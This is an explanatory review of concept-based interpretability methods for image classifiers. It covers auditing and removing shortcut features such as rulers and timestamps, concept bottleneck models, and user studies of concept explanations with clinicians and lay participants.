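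The more concepts an auditor tests, the more of them will be correlated with the real shortcut. Suppose a layer's only unit responds to rulers, and its correlation with them is 0.8. Skin markings do not affect the unit, but they often appear with rulers (a correlation of 0.5), so their correlation with the unit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. When each concept is tested alone, rulers explain 0.8² = 64% of the unit's variance and skin markings explain 0.4² = 16%.

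ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues published in August 2026, divides the variance among all the concepts together. For one layer it works as follows:

1. Record the layer's activations for a few hundred images, with labels for every concept and for the outcome. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of units that have the highest covariance. Subtract what this pair accounts for and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
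3. For each pair, compute the share of the layer's variance that the concepts explain.
4. Rank the concepts by their weight in the mix and add them to a regression in that order. Each concept receives only the variance it explains beyond the concepts ranked above it.
5. Add up each concept's shares over all pairs. The remainder is the unexplained share.

In the example, rulers rank first and receive 64%. Skin markings add nothing beyond rulers and receive 0%, which leaves 36% unexplained. Because the table also includes the outcome, a concept does not receive credit merely for occurring with melanoma.

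Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images with known answers. They scored error on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the two layers before the output, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. When they raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the measured importance of the irrelevant ones grew 8 to 12 times with linear classifiers but at most 1.2 times with ICON.

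They then trained ten networks, inserting a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, into 0% to 90% of the melanoma photographs, depending on the network. As that percentage increased, the circle's share of the importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. They also audited the network that had never seen the circle, using photographs in which the correlation between circle and melanoma was as high as 0.94. ICON assigned the circle less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while linear classifiers assigned it up to 12%.

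ICON results suggested that a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans relied mainly on sex. When the researchers trained a network on data in which sex did not predict drinking, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For a network that predicts age, ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age itself and under 1% to scanner settings and other concepts.

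ICON left the other 22% of that output unexplained. A large unexplained share can be a sign that the list may be missing a concept, which partly addresses the problem that Adebayo and colleagues raised, but it can also mean that the network encodes a listed concept non-linearly. ICON's ranking rule is also a convention. If a network used both rulers and skin markings, the rule would assign their shared variance to the stronger one and could make the weaker look harmless. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming any finding with a separate experiment.

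### Removing a concept direction

After confirming a shortcut, a developer could delete the affected images and retrain the model, but this also discards useful data. Anders and colleagues instead developed class artifact compensation, which represents the shortcut by a unit-length CAV, h, and has two versions.

**Projection** changes the activation a while the network is in use:

a′ = a − (h·a − m)h

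Here m is the average of h·a over images without the shortcut. If h is (0.6, 0.8), a is (3, 1) and m is 0.6, then h·a is 2.6. The corrected activation is (1.8, −0.6), and its dot product with h is 0.6, which equals m. The correction requires no further training of the network.

**Augmentation** adds the shortcut to images or activations of every class during brief further training. The shortcut then no longer indicates one class, so the network must learn to use other features. Anders and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with 20% of the training images of one class coloured. The networks were about 99% accurate on ordinary test digits, but some fell to 10% when every digit was coloured. After further training, they did almost as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones. Results on ImageNet were less consistent. Accuracy on altered images of one class recovered to about 50%,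 but for some small watermarks the further training made no visible difference.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, added a **gradient penalty** to the training loss:

L = (∇f(a)·h)²

∇f(a) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activation, so the penalty is the square of the sensitivity that TCAV measures. Training with this penalty makes the output flat along h. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy, first on ordinary test images and then on images that all contain the shortcut. The first three shortcuts are artificial, but the collar is real. Celebrities with visible collars seldom have blond hair in the data, and the network used this to predict hair colour.

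| Correction | Brighter hand X-rays | Hidden pattern in skin photographs | Timestamp in ImageNet photographs | Collar in portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% / 49.8% | 76.2% / 34.9% | 68.7% / 43.5% | 93.7% / 82.8% |
| Projection | 78.9% / 77.4% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 68.3% / 62.6% | 56.6% / 60.8% |
| Augmentation | 77.8% / 69.0% | 75.2% / 49.5% | 67.7% / 60.9% | 93.0% / 90.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 78.8% / 77.7% | 74.3% / 57.0% | 68.5% / 62.6% | 93.6% / 92.6% |

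The gradient penalty was the most reliable correction, though it recovered only about half of the lost accuracy on the skin photographs. On another network, EfficientNet-B0, projection cut accuracy on ordinary skin photographs from 84.2% to 19.7%. All these methods also need a CAV that points in the right direction. On VGG-16, the cosine similarity with the true change in activation was over 0.9 for pattern-based CAVs but under 0.6 for classifier-based CAVs.

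### Side effects on classes and groups

Removing a concept affects every class that uses it. When Dreyer and colleagues removed the timestamp, a shortcut for the fish class "tench", projection and augmentation lowered accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", where displayed numbers are useful evidence. The gradient penalty avoided this when they applied it only to the score for "tench".

A CAV may also overlap with a valid concept. Pahde and colleagues (2025) call this "collateral damage" and give the example of colour patterns that indicate melanoma, which a network may represent together with natural variation in skin tone. A correction aimed at one could then harm the other, and average accuracy could hide a loss for patients with a particular skin tone. A re-test should therefore report accuracy for groups that the correction did not target.

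*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) limits such damage by correcting an activation only under set conditions, for instance when the shortcut has influenced the prediction. In the 2025 study, a reactive form of projection gave these results for ResNet-50:

| Inserted shortcut | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope circle, skin lesions | 87% | 60% |
| Timestamp, images of the digestive tract | 97% | 92% |
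| Extra brightness, chest X-rays | 81% | 76% |

The 27-point gap on skin lesions shows how much of a shortcut's effect can remain after a correction. Pahde and colleagues point out that these methods suppress a bad strategy but don't necessarily lead the model to learn a good one. Rane and colleagues suggest that steering networks along ICON's directions might reduce the damage to related concepts, but they have not tested this.

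### Whether a bottleneck protects by itself

A CBM can still learn shortcuts that are not on its concept list. Koh and colleagues tested this by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared in one kind of scene in training, and they reassigned the scenes for testing. The CBMs got about half of the test birds wrong, while an ordinary network got more than 60% wrong. The CBMs probably did better because species share concepts. Birds with black wings appeared in many kinds of scene, so the background was a poor guide to black wings.

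The protection was only partial, since the same kinds of CBM misidentify 20% to 24% of birds in the original photographs. A concept encoder can also learn its own shortcuts. For example, the CUB model that Saralajew and colleagues tested used the head as a substitute for the wings. An X-ray model could similarly learn to predict a bone spur whenever it detects a certain hospital's tag, and its list of concepts would still look medically sound.

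A shortcut can also be on the list. In that case it is visible, and a user can remove it. Suppose a post-hoc CBM for melanoma computes

score = 2 × irregular border + 1.5 × ruler − 1

For a lesion with a border value of 0.2 and a ruler value of 0.9, the score is 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68. Deleting the ruler's weight lowers the score to −0.6 and the probability to 0.35. The edit applies to every future image. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou reported that such edits, made without any data from the new setting, improved accuracy when the training shortcut no longer held.

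After the edit, a ruler still raises the score if the direction for "irregular border" overlaps with the one for rulers. In the residual variant, a ruler can also affect the score through the side channel. Deleting the ruler term lowers the scores of real melanomas photographed with a ruler, because training chose the constant, −1, to suit a model with that term. The developer should therefore check how many melanomas the edited model misses and adjust the constant if necessary.

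### Correcting explanations during training

In a widely used test, each handwritten digit has its own colour in the training data but not in the test data. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, report that a simple network was 100% accurate on the training data and 23% accurate on the test data. A saliency map for a misclassified zero highlights the digit, which looks like the right place, so there are no wrong pixels to mark as a correction.

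Their own model first turns a picture into a table that lists each object's size, shape, material and colour, then predicts the class from the table. It can still learn shortcuts. If a class is defined by a large cube and a large cylinder, but every such cube in the training data is grey, the model can learn to look for grey. But the table lets a person state a rule such as "never focus on the color". Training then adds a penalty that grows with the importance of the colour entries. One rule can cover a whole class or dataset, whereas pixel corrections need a mask for each image.

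Stammer and colleagues report that this feedback could stop the model from relying on such features. But the penalty acts on the model's explanation, and Anders and colleagues warn that training can change an explanation without changing the predictions. So a lower importance score for colour is not enough to show that the shortcut is gone. The model also has to classify pictures correctly when the cubes are other colours.

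## Whether concept explanations help people decide, including clinicians

Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation is useful, because a model can have accurate concepts and no known shortcuts and still not help anyone make better decisions. People may ignore the concepts, misread them, or accept a wrong answer more readily because it comes with reasons. In the HIVE studies of prototype networks, participants who saw explanations accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

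### How to test whether explanations help

The cleanest design randomly assigns people to do the same task with one of four kinds of support:

- **No help.**
- **Label only.** People see the model's prediction.
- **Concepts shown.** They see the prediction and the concepts that the model detected.
- **Editable concepts.** They can also change the concepts, and the model then recomputes its prediction.

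Comparing people who see only the model's predicted label with people who get no help measures the value of the advice. Comparing people who also see the concepts with those who see only the label measures what the explanation adds. Without a label-only group, researchers cannot separate the two effects, because a good model may improve people's decisions whether or not it explains its answers.

Researchers also need to measure people's accuracy separately for the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. With one explanation, people are right on 95% of the cases the model gets right and 35% of those it gets wrong. With another, the figures are 85% and 75%. Both groups average 83%. But if the model's accuracy falls to 60% in a new hospital and these rates stay the same, the averages become 71% and 81%.

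### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues used this design in two online studies with 705 participants, who made 6,959 judgements. Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The CBM had classified eight of them correctly, so anyone who always copied its label would score 80%. Both CBMs had six concepts, far fewer than the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested.

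In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Most people have seen such emails, but concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone" are partly subjective. In the second, 342 people tried to tell Le Conte's sparrows and Savannah sparrows apart. Few people know these birds, but features such as a striped chest are easy to see. Bogani and colleagues used only photographs that showed all the relevant parts of the bird, and checked the concept labels by hand to avoid the errors in CUB's species-level labels.

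| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows the model got right | Sparrows the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Concepts shown | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures in the last column follow from the two columns before it, since the model got eight of every ten birds right. Rounding could shift them by up to five points.

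On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than without help, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help. Accuracy with concepts was two points higher than with the label alone on emails and three or four points higher on sparrows. These differences were not significant and could be due to chance, so they don't show that concepts help more than the label alone.

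The results were mixed when the model was wrong. When the CBM misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. Helping people catch the model's mistakes is the main benefit an explanation should have, but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). On misclassified sparrows, people who saw concepts they could not edit seem to have done no better than the label-only group, and worse than people without help. None of the differences on misclassified sparrows was significant, but each person saw only two such birds, from a pool of four, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

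### What people gain from editing

Participants who could edit concepts did so by clicking to switch them on or off. On average, they made 6.9 changes over ten emails and 9.6 over ten birds. They were more likely to change concepts the model had detected wrongly. On emails, they changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correct ones. On sparrows, they changed 33% and 5%.

Editing concepts was associated with better decisions only on sparrows, where people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs help most when people find the task hard and the concepts easy to recognise.

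Another possible reason is that correcting concepts could fix every sparrow error in the test set but could do little for the email model's overall accuracy. Replacing predicted concepts with the annotated values raised label accuracy from 81.4% to 100% for the sparrow model, but only from 92.3% to 93% for the email model.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues left them out, the editable group's accuracy on sparrows rose from 83% to 86%, which was significantly better than the label-only group's 79%, but again only barely (p = 0.049). On emails, the editable group had no significant advantage over the label-only group even without the non-editors.

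The sparrow result may partly reflect self-selection. People who chose to edit may have been more motivated or attentive, and might have done better with any kind of support. The label-only group still included its less motivated members, so the groups were no longer comparable. Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because excluding people who did not edit did not produce a similar gain on emails.

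However, the email results moved in the same direction. The editable group's odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.15 times those of the label-only group with everyone included, and 1.41 times without the non-editors. On sparrows, excluding the non-editors raised the ratio from 1.39 to 1.91. A fairer test would require everyone in the editable group to check each concept and ask the label-only group to put in similar effort.

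Interacting with the concepts may also have slightly reduced trust. Overall trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups with AI support. But once the non-editors were excluded, people with editable concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. On a seven-point scale, their median rating was 3.5 on emails and 4 on sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 for the label-only group. The other seven trust questions showed no difference. Lower trust may have been appropriate, since the model was wrong on a fifth of the items and these participants could see its concept errors.

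An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data suggests that people who could not edit the model's concepts tended to reject correct labels more often as the number of wrong concepts grew, while people who could edit them did not. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the trend among people who could not edit the concepts was not.

The sparrow study also lost participants unevenly across groups. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of 551 people, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 had no help and only nine had editable concepts. The unaided people who remained may have been unusually attentive, in which case the study understates the benefit of support. To refill the depleted groups, the researchers assigned the last 151 participants to particular groups instead of at random, but the results did not change when they analysed only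 the first 400.

### Two smaller studies

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) tested whether concept explanations help people learn to play games. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert program play, and then played three more games. Some saw explanations of the program's moves, for example that a move in Connect 4 takes the centre and makes three in a row.

Players who saw concept-based explanations improved more than players who saw no explanations, or only the moves or their estimated values. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, only a shortened explanation had this effect. It left out the less urgent concepts and combined repeated advice.

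These experiments did include groups without explanations, with 15 people in each group. But participants played both sets of scored games alone, so the results show that people can learn from concepts, not whether they make better decisions with the model's help. Participants also could not edit the concepts.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people edit the model's concepts. Twelve dermatology specialists each diagnosed ten skin photographs with a CBM. The model was right on 70% of the photographs, and the specialists were right 78.3% of the time. Seven specialists made 93 edits in total, of which only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. All twelve could edit the concepts, so the study cannot show whether they would have done just as well alone or with only the model's label.

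Specialists who made no edits agreed with the model on 81.8% of the photographs. On photographs where a specialist edited a concept, agreement with the model's original diagnosis was 65.6%. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that editing brings trust closer to the model's true accuracy. But specialists may also edit concepts because they already disagree with the diagnosis.

In their second study, 104 people played Blackjack in eight groups of 13, with an accurate or a less accurate model suggesting moves. Players who saw the model's concepts did better than players who saw only the suggested move (p = 0.042). With the accurate model, they chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the suggestion. Letting players edit the concepts did not significantly improve their play further.

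No group played every game without the model. Players made 74.4% of moves correctly in their first game, which was unaided, but their later improvement could come from practice as well as from the model. Bogani and colleagues also note that players had to edit yes-or-no concepts with continuous sliders, so the meaning of a middle setting was unclear.

### Why medicine suits concepts, and why it is hard

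Clinicians already reason with named findings. Radiologists grade knee arthritis by signs such as bone spurs, and dermatologists use checklists of visible features to recognise melanoma. A doctor can therefore check the concepts a CBM predicts against the image. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* notes that the doctor can also correct those concepts to update the diagnosis.

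The main obstacles are the effort of labelling, disagreement between experts and incomplete lists of concepts. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) encountered all three in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Their system detects features from a fixed list in magnified photographs of skin, and diagnoses a melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. It is in effect a CBM whose label predictor is a simple rule. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 photographs of melanomas and moles to train it. One labelled every photograph, and the others each labelled 200 to 300 lesions.

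Experts often disagreed about which features a lesion had. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between two clinicians' lists of features on a scale from 0 to 1, where two clinicians who each name three features and have one in common score 0.33. The average overlap was 0.28 between clinicians and 0.27 between the system and clinicians, so the system agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

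The dermatologists may also have chosen features that they expected to see, because they knew each lesion's biopsy result and had to select features that explained it. One concept on the list, "melanoma simulator", describes a mole that looks like a melanoma. Only someone who believes the lesion is benign can apply it, so it partly repeats the diagnosis. One dermatologist chose it for most moles, and it became the system's most common explanation for a mole, although many clinicians in the later study disagreed with that explanation.

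Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that a system limited to a fixed list may also miss patterns that dermatologists have not noticed. Dermatologists have no agreed guidelines for distinguishing melanomas from moles in these photographs, and they use different vocabularies, so any list will be unfamiliar to some of them.

Image-text models could reduce the cost of labels. MONET, a dermatology model from 2024, was trained on 105,550 image-text pairs from medical papers and textbooks. It can score how well a phrase such as "ulcer" fits a photograph, much as CLIP does for everyday images. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, its main uses are finding images that show a concept, labelling images and evaluating other models in research.

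An analyst could also use these scores to audit a collection of images for shortcuts such as rulers. As with CLIP's labels, a dermatologist should first check a sample of the scores by hand.

### What happened when clinicians used the explanations

Chanda and colleagues tested their system with 116 clinicians, who diagnosed lesions first on their own, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. The explanation listed the detected features and marked them on the photograph. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles.

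| Support | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 66.2% |
| Diagnosis only | 72.3% |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% |

The diagnosis clearly helped, but the further 0.9 points from the explanation were not significant (p = 0.34). The system alone scored 81% on its test set, so the clinicians may not have made full use of its advice.

The explanations did raise clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. Agreement with the system's wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 67.9%, which was not statistically significant but is a reason for caution. If confidence and trust increase without accuracy, errors could become harder to catch. Clinicians also tended to trust the system slightly more when its reasons for diagnosing a melanoma matched their own, but matching reasons do not guarantee that the diagnosis is correct.

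A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. The 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions, first with the system's diagnosis and then with the explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

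The researchers suggest that the results differ from the earlier study's because the system was more accurate, the dermatologists had fewer tasks, and the explanation showed only the feature the system was most confident about. But the dermatologists saw the same lesions in both phases, always in the same order, so some of the gain could come from taking a second look. A group that saw the diagnosis alone both times would have shown how much. Among the 25 dermatologists tested with a dedicated eye-tracking device, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

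The new system also has a weaker link between concepts and diagnosis. So that it can learn from photographs without feature labels, it has a separate output that predicts the diagnosis directly, alongside the one that predicts features. A displayed feature may therefore not have influenced the diagnosis, as is also true of Koh and colleagues' network that predicts concepts as a side task.

Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points on the images when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed. They averaged 19.6 stops against 14.2 when they saw only the diagnosis, and 22.7 against 16.7 when they also saw the explanation, which gave them more to look at.

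### Other specialties and routine use

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 participants at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones. These opinions are weaker evidence than diagnostic accuracy, since clinicians in the first Chanda study trusted explanations that did not significantly improve their diagnoses.

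The review's most informative comparison is on prostate MRI scans. Ten radiologists gave poor ratings to explanations that highlight image regions, and in a related study such explanations did not improve lesion detection. Seven radiologists who used interactive concept explanations reported better understanding and trust, and scored lesions more accurately on the standard scale for prostate cancer risk. These were small, separate studies with different designs, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the difference.

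Randomised experiments with physicians are feasible. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a radiology experiment that assigned 24 physicians to work without AI and 77 to three kinds of output from a language model. It tested written explanations instead of concepts, but the same design would work for a CBM.

Evidence from patient care is even scarcer. In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, an AI system outperformed dermatologists at several German centres, but the study did not evaluate explanations or measure how the system changed doctors' decisions. BC-LLM was used to build a hospital readmission model from clinical notes, but the tests of that model did not measure whether it improves care.

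None of these studies reports a concept-based system in routine clinical use, though some hospitals may use one without publishing results. The published tests of the melanoma systems took place under artificial conditions. Half of the lesions in the 2025 study were melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are benign, and the dermatologists had no information about the patients. Chanda and colleagues call for prospective studies in real clinics to test whether explanations improve on the diagnosis alone.
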